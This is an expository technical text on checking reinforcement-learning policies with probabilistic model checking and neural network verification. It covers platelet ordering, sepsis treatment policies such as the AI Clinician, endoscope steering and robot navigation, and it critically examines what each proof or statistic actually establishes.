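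For the last row, Gross used the formula P=? [ (stock ≥ 5) U≤200 empty ] and concluded that about half of all stockouts come without a low-stock warning, while in the other half a gradual decline gives staff time to react. The formula supports the first part better than the second, because it leaves out any run in which the stock fell below five earlier, even if it recovered and the stockout came suddenly weeks later. The share of stockouts without a useful warning is therefore at least about half.

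The stockout probability also covers fewer cases than the word "empty" suggests, because the model counts stock after the morning delivery. A store that ran out on Tuesday does not count as empty if an order arrives on Wednesday. In the example above, six units of demand went unmet without adding to the stockout probability. Stockouts can register only when no delivery follows, mainly on Sunday and Monday mornings. The probability that some patient goes without platelets could therefore be much higher than 2.9 per cent. Similarly, Gross treats a full store as a sign of potential waste, but units can also expire in a store that is nearly empty. Storm computes only the probability specified by the formula, but a blood bank manager who watched a few runs might notice either problem.

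### How many runs would an observer need?

Watching is a poor way to estimate the 2.9 per cent itself. Each run has a probability of 1 − 0.029 = 0.971 of containing no stockout. If the runs are independent, the probability that 20 runs contain none is

0.971²⁰ ≈ 0.56

Someone who views 20 runs, or 2,000 simulated days, will see no stockout about 56 per cent of the time. They would need 102 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

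The same reasoning shows what an observer can conclude after N runs without a failure. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of N clean runs is (1 − p)ᴺ. The usual convention is to rule out any p for which this chance is below 5 per cent. The boundary is where

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, or N · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N, which gives the earlier figure of one in a thousand for 3,000 clean runs. For 20 clean runs, the approximation gives 15 per cent and the exact equation 14 per cent, so the observer cannot confirm the 5 per cent limit. Confirming it takes 59 clean runs, and the platelet policy would produce that many only about 18 per cent of the time, even though it meets the limit.

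Automated simulation does much better. With 10,000 simulated runs, a computer could estimate the stockout probability to within about 0.3 percentage points, accurate enough for the 5 per cent limit. Model checking has a clearer advantage with very rare events. Confirming a risk of 3 in 10 billion by simulation would take nearly 10 billion runs without the event. Simulating one policy also cannot show what the best possible policy would achieve.

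The policy's order sizes include an even more extreme case. Gross calculated the expected number of steps before the policy first chooses each size. It chooses most sizes fairly soon and never chooses some (the paper gives both six and seven as the number never chosen). It first orders 19 units after an expected 400 million steps, or about 550,000 years, so nobody would discover by watching it that it breaks the action rule "never order 19 units".

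### Explaining the policy's orders

Gross also disconnected the network's inputs one at a time and recalculated the stockout probability. The probability rose from 2.9 to about 33 per cent without the number of units with five days left, and to about 28 per cent without the number with four days left. Disconnecting the day of the week slightly lowered the risk, which is surprising because a good policy should build up stock before the weekend.

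Disconnecting the pending-order input had no effect. Gross suggests that the policy has learned to get enough information from the stock alone. A simpler explanation is that every order in this model arrives before the next decision, so no order is outstanding when the policy chooses. The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show whether the network could handle longer delivery times.

In another test, Gross replaced every order of 14 units with an order of 6. The policy orders 14 units in 11.8 per cent of its reachable states, yet the stockout probability barely changed, from 2.9 to 2.87 per cent. Gross concludes that the policy places these orders when it already has plenty of stock. That may be right, but the small change could also have other causes. These states may seldom occur, even though they make up 11.8 per cent of the total, and unmet demand on weekdays mostly does not count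 as a stockout.

### Assumptions and the number of states

All these probabilities depend on the demand model. Its averages come from a single Dutch blood bank, and it treats each day's demand as independent of the previous day's, although demand could stay high for several days after a major accident. Even under an ordinary Poisson distribution with an average of 8, demand would exceed the cut-off of 20 on about one Wednesday in 10,000. Such rare demand hardly affects a result of 2.9 per cent, but a result of 3 in 10 billion depends on modelling it correctly.

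COOL-MC also needs a finite set of actions, which whole-number orders provide, and a policy without memory. A policy that used last week's demand would need memory unless the modeller added that demand to the state. The calculation assumes that the network receives the true stock, with no counting errors or late database entries.

Adding information to the state can make the number of possible states grow rapidly, which computer scientists call state-space explosion. The eight features have about 12.4 billion combinations of values, although the limit on total stock rules out most of them. There are 324,632 ways to divide up to 30 units among five shelf lives. If the model counted single pools, with room for 120, there would be about 235 million.

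Fixing the policy does not always shrink the model as much as it did here. Gross, Jansen and colleagues tested COOL-MC on a game in which an agent must avoid two moving obstacles on a grid. On a 10-by-10 grid, the agent and the obstacles can each be in 100 places, so there are 100³ = 1,000,000 combinations, and the policy's chain contains all of them. The full model had only slightly more states but four times as many transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it. The policy's chain fitted on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. On a 12-by-12 grid, the chain had almost three million states and the check failed.

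### Policies that choose at random

Some policies give each action a probability and then draw one at random. COOL-MC originally handled them by following only the likeliest action. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action with a probability above zero. If π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, the chain moves from s to s′ with probability

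Σ π(a | s) · Tr(s, a, s′), summed over all actions a

For example, if the policy chooses "up" with probability 0.3 and "up" leads to a certain state with probability 0.2, this action contributes 0.06 to the probability of moving to that state.

In a version of the game Crazy Climber, the probability of eventually hitting a falling object was 0 when the policy always took its most likely action and 1 when it chose actions at random according to its trained probabilities. With no time limit, even a tiny recurring risk makes a collision certain eventually, so the second result does not mean that collisions are frequent. A formula with a step limit would be more informative. Random choices also lead to more states, which makes the calculation take longer. For a game with two moving obstacles, the time rose from 1.5 to 1,325 seconds, though the collision probability within 100 steps was 0.84 either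 way.

PPO normally trains stochastic policies, but Gross's platelet paper defines the policy as deterministic. Its results therefore apply only if the installed program also places the same order every time it is in a given state.

### Errors in what the policy observes

A model checker can also calculate how much damage wrong readings could do. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) allow one reading to be wrong by up to a fixed amount. In each state, they collect every action the policy would take for readings within that range. This gives an MDP in which an imagined adversary picks the reading, and Storm calculates the worst probability the adversary can achieve.

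For a taxi policy, the probability of running out of fuel with a passenger aboard was 0 with correct readings. It rose to 1 when the fuel reading could be wrong by two units. In a simple stock-market task, an error of one in the selling price raised the maximum probability of bankruptcy from 0 to 0.81.

These are worst cases, in which every error comes at the most harmful moment. Ordinary counting mistakes in a blood bank would do less damage. If those mistakes were independent and their probabilities were known, a checker could average over them as it does over a policy's random choices. Gross proposes testing the platelet policy with disturbed stock counts but reports no such test.

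### Checking language models

Language models can serve as policies too. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) used COOL-MC to convert each reachable state into a text prompt, send it to a language model and convert the reply into an action. They fixed the random seeds so that the same prompt always produced the same reply. On a slippery four-by-four Frozen Lake, four of five small open models fell into the water with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth never fell in, but it reached only four states, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven squares, so it never reached the goal either. Querying the models was slow, with one taking over four hours for 17 states.

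Newer models did far better when they wrote policies instead of acting as the policy themselves. In the paper on weight-space programming, Gross asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro to write the weights of small neural networks directly, then checked each network with Storm. In all 18 runs on three tasks, the first network achieved the highest possible probability of success. However, six taxi networks always completed two jobs, but two of them never completed a third when Gross extended the task.

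Another run shows, like Bastani and colleagues' corridor, that a count of correct decisions can mislead. The taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel. The first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of states, yet met the requirement with probability 1. After a round of corrections, it chose an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of states and met the requirement with probability 0. The percentage included many states that the taxi never enters, while a single bad choice on its route can be enough to break the requirement every time. The language model repaired the network after one round of feedback from the model checker.

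Checking the text that a language model writes is much harder, because thousands of words or word fragments (tokens) can come next. In *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) keep only the most likely tokens at each step. One experiment kept at most 15 tokens, up to a combined probability of 80 per cent. Generating five tokens with the model Mistral-7B still produced about 255,000 states. The calculated probability that the text would lean towards male terms was 3.65 per cent. But leaving out 20 per cent at each of five steps can discard two thirds of the total probability, so the true probability could be much higher.

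The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes models of agents that use tools. The states in these models record the task, the agent's memory and its previous tool calls. Some of the models treat the language model's choices as arbitrary. A proof about such a model covers every choice the language model could make within it, but cannot establish how likely a particular failure is.

People may also ask a language model to explain a policy. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) used a model checker to grade language models' answers to questions that such explanations depend on, such as which action is best in a given state or which of two states is safer. A reasoning model passed 85 per cent of the tests and a mid-sized model passed 70 per cent. A model with one billion parameters did worse than random guessing.

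## Sepsis dosing: clinical review and model checking of one problem

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure often falls, and doctors in intensive care raise it with fluids from a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment can leave the organs without enough blood, but excess fluid can collect in the lungs, and too much vasopressor raises the risk of bleeding and stroke. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach as giving fluids until they stop helping and then adding vasopressors, to keep the mean arterial pressure above 65 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Doctors still disagree about this target and about how to balance the two treatments, so a reviewer often has no agreed answer to compare a policy with.

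### The AI Clinician

In 2018, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, presented a policy that recommends doses of both treatments. They built it from about 17,000 intensive-care admissions:

1. Divide each patient's stay into blocks of four hours, and summarize each block in 48 measurements, such as age, blood pressure and recent treatment.
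2. Sort the blocks into 750 clusters of similar patients. Each cluster becomes a state of an MDP.
3. Divide the doses of each treatment into five levels, which gives 25 actions. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting what happened to patients in each cluster after each action.
4. Set a reward of +100 for a patient who is alive after 90 days and −100 for one who is not, then calculate the policy with the highest expected reward.

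The result is a table of 750 rows, each with one pair of doses. Anyone could print it, but a row such as "cluster 517: action 8" means little to a doctor who doesn't know which patients belong to cluster 517.

Testing the policy on patients would have been dangerous, so Komorowski and colleagues estimated its value from the records. Their method, weighted importance sampling, gives each recorded patient the weight

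w = Πₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(a | s) is again the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s, and b(a | s) is the proportion of doctors who chose it. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. Patients count most if their doctors did what the policy recommends, and for little or nothing if their doctors did something else. Suppose doctors and the policy agree on half of all decisions, independently of each other. Only about one patient in 16,000 would then have received the recommended doses throughout a stay of 14 blocks, so a handful of patients can determine the estimate.

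### What reviewers found

*Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) points out that, in the published evaluation, a policy that never treats anyone scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 versions of the model that Komorowski and colleagues had built. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) replies that the method scores such a policy only on patients who received no treatment, who were the healthiest. It argues that the AI Clinician does not benefit in this way, because it recommends more vasopressors than doctors gave. This answers only part of the objection, because patients who happened to receive the recommended doses may also have been healthier than others in ways that the 48 measurements miss.

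Jeter and colleagues also trained their own version on 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. They plotted its recommendations for one patient, whose blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg for hours while the policy recommended no treatment. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model and that they did not believe in "proof-by-example". One bad case is weak evidence about average performance, but it can show that a policy breaks a rule that allows no exceptions. Because this case came from a different model, it does not show that the original policy breaks such a rule.

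In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician using its published code. They searched for states where the policy recommended far more treatment than doctors usually gave, or where the model predicted surprisingly good outcomes. They then compared the model's predictions for two patients with those patients' full medical notes.

The first patient was recovering well from heart surgery. Doctors usually gave patients in her cluster 30 ml of fluid over four hours and no vasopressors. The policy recommended 848 ml and a vasopressor dose of 0.13 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per minute (µg/kg/min). Her notes contained no reason for this treatment, and the extra fluid could have harmed her lungs.

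The recommendation rested on six patients in the training data, all of whom survived. Of the 161 patients who received the usual treatment, 148 (92 per cent) survived. If the true survival rate were 92 per cent for both treatments, all six patients would survive about 60 per cent of the time, so their survival is hardly evidence for the larger doses. By the same calculation as for clean test runs, it is also compatible with a death rate as high as 39 per cent.

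Ji and colleagues found the same pattern in the 100 clusters where doctors had most rarely chosen the recommended action. The records contained about six examples of that action per cluster. The doctors' most common choice included no vasopressors in 99 of these clusters, but the policy recommended them in 87, often in large doses. Komorowski and colleagues had written that the policy recommends only decisions that doctors made fairly often. Their evidence was that more than 5 per cent of doctors took the recommended action in 513 of the 750 clusters, but in the other 237, 5 per cent or fewer did.

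The second patient had advanced lung cancer and died, but all five of the model's simulated runs ended in survival, two of them within the first four hours. Ji and colleagues traced such early endings to how the data were prepared. The records stop after 20 blocks, and the preparation adds an artificial step from the last block to "survived" or "died", even for patients who are still in intensive care. The model therefore learns that a critically ill patient may leave at any moment. More than half of its simulated survivors (52.8 per cent) left while still on vasopressors, compared with 4.9 per cent of the survivors discharged in the training data.

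A statistical check by Komorowski and colleagues had not revealed this. In their 2.5 million simulated stays, mortality was 22.47 per cent, against 22.5 per cent in the records, and the average length was 14.51 blocks, against 14.42. But the simulation produced far too many short stays. Ji and colleagues looked at the distribution of lengths only after the predictions for two patients had seemed implausible.

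### Counting four hazards

Reading the notes for every decision takes too long, so in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022), Festor, Jia and colleagues asked experts to define hazards that a computer could count. The team included several of the AI Clinician's developers. Two of the hazards are defined using central venous pressure (CVP), a rough indicator of how much fluid is in the circulation.

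| Hazard | Patient's condition | Dose | Recorded cases of the condition | Doctors gave this dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Mean pressure below 55 | No vasopressors and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | Mean pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressors | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | Mean pressure and CVP at most 55 and 5 | No fluids | 661 | 356 (54%) |
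| D | Mean pressure at least 75, CVP at least 15, more than 10 litres of accumulated fluid | More than 240 ml of fluid an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

All four are action rules, so checking them requires no model of how patients respond. Festor and colleagues applied them to 984,269 recorded decision points. Doctors made 21,489 hazardous choices, and the original AI Clinician would have made 20,079. (The doctors' counts in the table add up to exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Decisions that match two hazards could explain this, but it may also be a slip.)

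Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a figure they found by trial and error. The retrained policy would have made 18,929 hazardous decisions, 12 per cent fewer than the doctors and 6 per cent fewer than the original policy.

This is an improvement, but the policy still breaks the rules. Each of the 18,929 hazardous choices is a counterexample to "never make a hazardous choice", and a verifier would report a violation after the first. The 30-point penalty discourages hazardous choices but doesn't forbid them. Survival is worth 200 points more than death, so the penalty is equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival probability. If the model predicts a larger gain than that from a hazardous dose, the policy will still choose it. The predicted gain can come from a few lucky cases, as it did for the heart patient.

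The count also covers only situations that arose under the doctors' treatment. If the policy had chosen the doses, patients would have had different blood pressures, and the policy could have made more or fewer hazardous choices.

Zero may not be the right target for these rules. Doctors left very low blood pressure almost untreated in more than half of the recorded cases, often in patients who were otherwise relatively well. Festor and colleagues add that some patients were probably dying and no longer receiving full treatment, while others, such as those with certain kinds of brain haemorrhage, may have needed unusually high pressure. A strict rule would have to list such exceptions, but the records do not always contain the information needed to recognize them.

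Four rules about single decisions also cannot detect a dangerous change between decisions. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, examined a neural network policy for sudden jumps in the vasopressor dose, which can make blood pressure rise or fall sharply. The policy changed its recommendation by more than 0.75 µg/kg/min from one block to the next at least once for 35 per cent of 2,160 test patients, while doctors had made such a change for 3 per cent. Jia and colleagues modified the policy and reduced its share to 8 per cent. This is again a large improvement, but the modified policy still violates any rule that forbids such jumps.

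### Can a policy that sees only clusters obey a rule about one patient?

The AI Clinician gives everyone in a cluster the same doses, but the four hazards depend on the individual's blood pressure. Let Allowed(x) be the set of dose pairs that the rules permit for patient x. The policy's choice π(c) for cluster c obeys the rules for every patient only if

π(c) ∈ ⋂ Allowed(x), taken over all patients x in cluster c

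so there must be at least one dose pair that the rules permit for all of them.

Suppose a cluster contains one patient with a mean pressure of 52 and another with 85. Hazard A rules out leaving the first patient untreated. The policy can comply by giving both patients a small dose of vasopressors, although the second may not need it.

Giving everyone a small dose of both treatments would avoid all four hazards, because A and C forbid giving too little and B and D forbid giving too much. A policy that ignored the patient could therefore bring the count to zero, if this dose were available in every cluster. It would also give vasopressors to many people with normal blood pressure, which none of the four rules forbids. The retrained policy moved in this direction by recommending more low doses of vasopressors.

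A more exact rule can be impossible to follow. If the rule required vasopressors below 55 and forbade them above 75, no dose would satisfy it for both patients in the example, so the policy would have to break it for one of them however long it trained.

Averaging over time causes a similar problem. Hourly pressures of 78, 76, 50 and 72 average 69, which hides the dangerous third reading. Jeter and colleagues describe how averaging could also teach the policy to give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is normal. If a patient's pressure drops and vasopressors restore it within the same four hours, the summary may show a normal pressure together with vasopressors.

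A computer could check the clusters instead of counting recorded patients. Each block belongs to the cluster with the nearest centre, so linear inequalities define each cluster's boundaries. For each cluster where the policy recommends no treatment, a solver could search for a point with a pressure below 55. This would cover patients who do not appear in the records, but the solver might return combinations of measurements that no living person could have.

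### Doctors as the last safeguard

The AI Clinician's developers intended it to advise doctors, who could reject a dangerous dose. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested whether doctors would do so, with 38 intensive-care physicians in a simulated ward where a mannequin was the patient and a researcher played the nurse. Each physician saw six patients, for 228 trials in total. For each patient, the physician prescribed doses, saw a recommendation with explanations and could revise the prescription. The physician then said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

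The physicians stopped 83 per cent of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29 per cent of the 152 safe ones. The first figure rises to 92 per cent if it includes cases in which they asked for a senior colleague's opinion, assuming the colleague would have rejected the dose. Physicians asked for help in 40 per cent of trials before they had seen any recommendation, so a request does not always mean they had noticed a danger.

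Rejecting safe advice matters more when unsafe advice is rare. A third of the recommendations in the experiment were unsafe, whereas about 2 per cent of the original AI Clinician's choices matched one of the four hazards. At the same rejection rates, physicians who saw 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them unsafe, would reject about 17 unsafe ones and 284 safe ones, so only about one rejection in 18 would prevent a hazard. Physicians who saw mostly sensible advice might also become less watchful.

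The experiment probably made unsafe advice easier to recognize than it would be in a hospital, because the researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves and made the unsafe ones extreme overdoses or underdoses. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that this could overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. A dose that is only moderately wrong, or wrong because of a condition missing from the data, would be harder to spot. Each trial also covered a single hour, so nobody could observe how a series of reasonable-looking doses turned out. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), another study of critical care physicians, uses a finer scale, with expert ratings for a grid of possible treatment plans.

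In one of each physician's two unsafe trials, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and accepted a dose they had first wanted to stop.

Explanations did not clearly help. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of 19 of the physicians. They looked at the screen more often when the advice was unsafe but did not pay significantly more attention to the explanations, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reported an earlier computer-based experiment with 86 doctors, in which AI advice changed fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour without an explanation and 85 ml an hour with one.

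### Model checking the ICU-Sepsis model

A model checker can calculate what happens over a patient's whole stay, which the hazard counts and the simulated ward leave out. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) provides a suitable model, an MDP for comparing learning algorithms. It was built from about 17,000 patient records using the AI Clinician's method of preparing data. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross encoded it with 717 states, including an artificial start state that distributes patients among the other states as in the records.

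Gross first calculated the limits for all possible policies. The highest survival probability satisfies

x(s) = maxₐ Σ Tr(s, a, s′) · x(s′), summed over all next states s′

with x = 1 for survival and x = 0 for death. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest. Storm found a range from 0.633 to 0.8751, so even the worst policy saves 63 per cent of the model's patients and even the best loses 12 per cent.

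Under every policy, at least 52.7 per cent of patients pass through a state labelled "low blood pressure". The label refers to the lowest quarter of values, not a medical threshold, and some patients may already be in such a state when they arrive. Gross also reports that at least 5 per cent of patients die without reaching severe organ failure, "even under the most favorable policy". This limit is correct, but the policy that achieves it may be far from favourable. It could lower the probability by causing severe organ failure before death, which would exclude those deaths from the count.

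### Training behind a shield

Gross then trained a network with four layers of 512 units. The network first learned to imitate the best policy that Storm had found. It then trained on 25,000 simulated stays with a shield that blocked every action except those Storm had identified as optimal for survival. When the network proposed a blocked action, the shield replaced it with one of the optimal actions, chosen at random.

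COOL-MC built the trained policy's Markov chain, as in the platelet study, and Storm calculated a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible. This was expected because the network had learned from Storm's own solution. The check was still useful because imitation can fail, and a network trained with a shield may come to depend on the shield's corrections. Gross describes the shield only as part of training, so the verified network apparently chose the right actions without it.

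A shield enforces only the constraint that its designer chooses. This one enforced optimal survival in the model, but no constraint against any of the four hazards. A hospital could instead use a shield that reads the patient's current blood pressure and replaces the policy's choice of "no treatment" whenever the pressure is below 55. This would prevent hazard A even if the policy saw only clusters, provided that the reading was correct. Doctors would have to choose the replacement dose, and the survival probability would need recalculating for the policy and the shield together.

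### What the survival figure conceals

The trained policy recommends no treatment in 32 per cent of states and the maximum level of fluids without vasopressors in 20 per cent. More than half of the model's patients receive this maximum-fluid treatment at some point. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressors than doctors gave. The dose levels make an exact comparison difficult, but the two policies seem to recommend different treatments. Each is optimal for its own model, and both models were built from the same hospital database.

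Gross also tested which measurements the network relies on. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours reduced survival more than removing any other input. A second test, which shuffled the values of one input at a time, ranked the same measurement first in 93.4 per cent of states. Gross concludes that the network may continue or adjust the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail where earlier doses don't reliably reflect how ill the patient is, for example in a hospital with different dosing habits.

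Another possible explanation is that the network may use any measurement that distinguishes the clusters well. It receives each cluster as one fixed list of 47 numbers, so it has only about 700 different inputs to separate. Fluid volumes run into hundreds or thousands of millilitres, so they could dominate the calculation if Gross did not rescale the inputs. In either case, a doctor would want to know about this reliance, which the survival probability does not show.

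The fixed inputs also limit the proof. Storm's result covers the network's decisions only at the cluster centres, and a real patient's measurements will almost never match a centre exactly. Gross sees the network's ability to respond to unfamiliar patients as an advantage, but the proof does not cover those responses. A hospital could first assign each patient to the nearest cluster, so that the network received only inputs that Gross had checked, but the policy would then again treat all patients in a cluster alike.

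### From the model to patients

The figure of 0.8751 is exact for the model, but it predicts what would happen to patients only if the model's transition probabilities describe the effects of the treatments. Hospital records alone are not enough to establish this, because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients, which can make treatment appear harmful.

Suppose a cluster contains 100 mildly ill and 100 severely ill patients who look the same in the recorded measurements. Doctors leave the mild cases untreated, and 95 survive. They treat the severe cases, and 70 survive, although only 50 would have survived without treatment. A model built from these records gives a survival probability of 0.95 without treatment and 0.70 with it. A model checker would correctly identify "no treatment" as the best policy in this model. If doctors followed that policy, 145 of the 200 patients would survive,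 compared with 165 before.

Choosing the best of many uncertain estimates also makes a policy look too good. If ten treatments all had a true survival rate of 80 per cent and doctors had tried each on six patients, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one treatment had no deaths. A calculation that picks the maximum would select that treatment and predict that everyone survives. Picking the minimum can likewise make the worst policy look too bad, so the true effect of treatment may be smaller than the range from 0.633 to 0.8751 suggests.

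In *How Consistent Are Clinicians*, Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024) found some evidence that the effect of different doses is hard to detect. They trained models on 33,779 patients to predict how the severity of sepsis would change over the next 6 to 18 hours. The models were only slightly less accurate when the actual doses were replaced with zero or shuffled among patients. The models may have used the dose data poorly, or doctors' choices may have differed too little to affect the outcome measurably. If the second explanation is right, the records contain little information about which doses work best, and model checking cannot supply the missing information.

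Another problem is that the records date from 2001 to 2012, and Gross warns that treatment standards may have changed since then. Choudhary and colleagues say that nobody should use ICU-Sepsis to guide medical practice, and Gross repeats the warning. Gross suggests building larger models from recent data and involving doctors in writing the specifications. Gross also says COOL-MC could answer questions such as how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient in a state with low blood pressure. This question is close to hazard A, but the paper does not report the answer.

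## Colonoscopy and robot navigation: testing a rule on every possible input

Festor and colleagues counted hazards in 984,269 recorded decisions, but that count doesn't show what the sepsis policy would do for a patient unlike any in the records. For an action rule, neural network verification can answer such questions because it covers every input in a region, including unrecorded ones. Researchers have applied it to policies that steer a simulated endoscope through the colon and to policies that drive a small robot around obstacles.

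### Writing a rule as a search problem

Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, studied the Turtlebot 3, a small wheeled robot that has to reach a target without a map. Its policy receives nine numbers: the distance to the nearest obstacle in seven directions, and the direction and distance of the target. It then chooses between moving forward by 5 cm and turning left or right by 30 degrees. One of the rules is that the robot must not move forward when an obstacle is directly ahead and it has room to turn. Amir and colleagues wrote this as a range for each input:

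| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance straight ahead | 0.135 to 0.185 m |
| Distance in the six other directions | 0.2 to 1 m |
| Direction of the target, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Distance of the target, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 0.2 to 1 |

The forbidden output is a higher score for "forward" than for either turn. The verifier searches for a counterexample, a combination of inputs within these ranges that produces the forbidden output. If it proves that none exists, the policy obeys the rule for every combination of inputs in these ranges.

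To run this search, the verifier translates the network into constraints. Each hidden unit first computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, which is a linear equation. The input ranges and the forbidden output are linear inequalities. Solvers have handled large systems of linear constraints for decades, but the unit's next step is harder to encode. The units in these networks are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave a positive sum unchanged and replace a negative one with zero, and no single linear equation describes both behaviours.

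### Splitting a ReLU into two cases

A solver can get around this by treating the two behaviours as separate cases. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 1 − 4x)

y = h₁ + h₂ − 1.5

Suppose a robot moves forward if y is positive, and the rule forbids this for every x between 0 and 1. Each hidden unit can take any value from 0 to 1, so simple bounds only show that y lies between −1.5 and 0.5. That range includes positive values, so the bounds don't show whether the robot obeys the rule. Splitting both units gives four cases, and y is linear within each.

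| First unit | Second unit | Inputs | Output y | Highest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| passes | passes | none (x would have to be at least 0.5 and at most 0.25) | – | – |
| passes | gives zero | 0.5 to 1 | 2x − 2.5 | −0.5 |
| gives zero | passes | 0 to 0.25 | −4x − 0.5 | −0.5 |
| gives zero | gives zero | 0.25 to 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The output is negative in every case, so the rule holds. If the last constant were 0.9 instead of 1.5, the third row would become y = 0.1 − 4x, and the solver would return a counterexample such as x = 0. The robot would move forward only for x below 0.025 or above 0.95, so someone who tested x = 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 would see no violation.

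Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so n units can produce 2ⁿ cases. Amir and colleagues' networks have 32 hidden units, enough for about 4.3 billion cases. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proves that the problem is NP-complete, so all known methods take exponential time in the worst case.

Most searches are much shorter than that. If the rule in the example covered only inputs from 0.5 to 1, the first unit would always pass its sum on and the second would always give zero, so there would be only one case to check. Narrow input regions fix the behavior of many units in this way. Katz and colleagues' algorithm also postpones splitting. It first solves the linear constraints without the ReLU constraints, then corrects the units whose values are wrong, and splits a unit into cases only if these corrections fail. Marabou, the verifier used in both robot studies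 below, extends this algorithm.

### Steering through a simulated colon

In a colonoscopy, a doctor pushes a flexible tube with a camera through the colon. This can be painful and occasionally perforates the colon wall. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation*, Corsi, Marzari and colleagues (2023) trained policies to steer the tip of a robotic endoscope in a simulator. The tip moves at a constant 3 mm per second, and the policy turns it up, down, left or right, or keeps it straight.

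The policy receives a simplified version of the camera image, which keeps the network small enough to verify. A program divides the image into a grid of four by four squares and gives the policy the average brightness of each square, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The endoscope's light makes a nearby wall look bright, and the four rules rely on this. If the squares along the upper edge have values between 0.8 and 1 and the other squares have values between 0 and 0.6, the policy must not steer up. The rules for down, left and right have the same form. None of the four specifies what the policy should do instead.

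Corsi and colleagues trained 5,000 policies on the hardest of four simulated colons and selected those that most reliably reached the end with few collisions. They then checked 300 policies per training method with the verifier VeriNet. The standard training method was PPO, which was also used to train the platelet policy.

| Rule | PPO policies that break it | L-PPO policies that break it |
|---|---|---|
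| Do not steer up towards a bright area | 300 | 221 |
| Do not steer down towards a bright area | 246 | 198 |
| Do not steer left towards a bright area | 80 | 53 |
| Do not steer right towards a bright area | 167 | 161 |
| Policies that obey all four rules | 0 | 3 |

L-PPO is a constrained version of PPO. It counts the time steps in which the endoscope touches the wall and tries to keep the average per run below a limit, here 500. It maximizes

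reward − λ · (contact steps − 500)

and raises the weight λ while the average is above the limit. Festor and colleagues had to find their penalty of 30 points by trial and error, whereas L-PPO adjusts its own. But it still controls only an average, and it counts wall contact, not violations of the four rules. This may be why violations became less common but remained frequent.

Both methods produced policies that always reached the end of all four colons, so the success rate did not show that every PPO policy breaks the first rule. Corsi and colleagues suggest that the policies rarely encountered a bright upper edge during training.

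Verification was more useful here for choosing a policy than for approving one. Picking the best of 300 policies by their test scores favours those that scored well by luck, just as picking the best-looking sepsis treatment does. Selecting the three L-PPO policies by proof avoids this problem, because each proof covers every input in the four regions. Obeying the rules did not require long detours, as one of the three took a shorter average path than the PPO policy in three of the four colons.

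The four regions leave gaps, however. If the endoscope faces the wall head-on, all 16 squares may be bright, and no rule applies because each requires the rest of the image to be fairly dark. An image with one square at 0.7 is also outside every region. The proofs show only that the three policies, which Corsi and colleagues call "completely safe", obey these four rules, and a policy that obeys them can still touch the wall.

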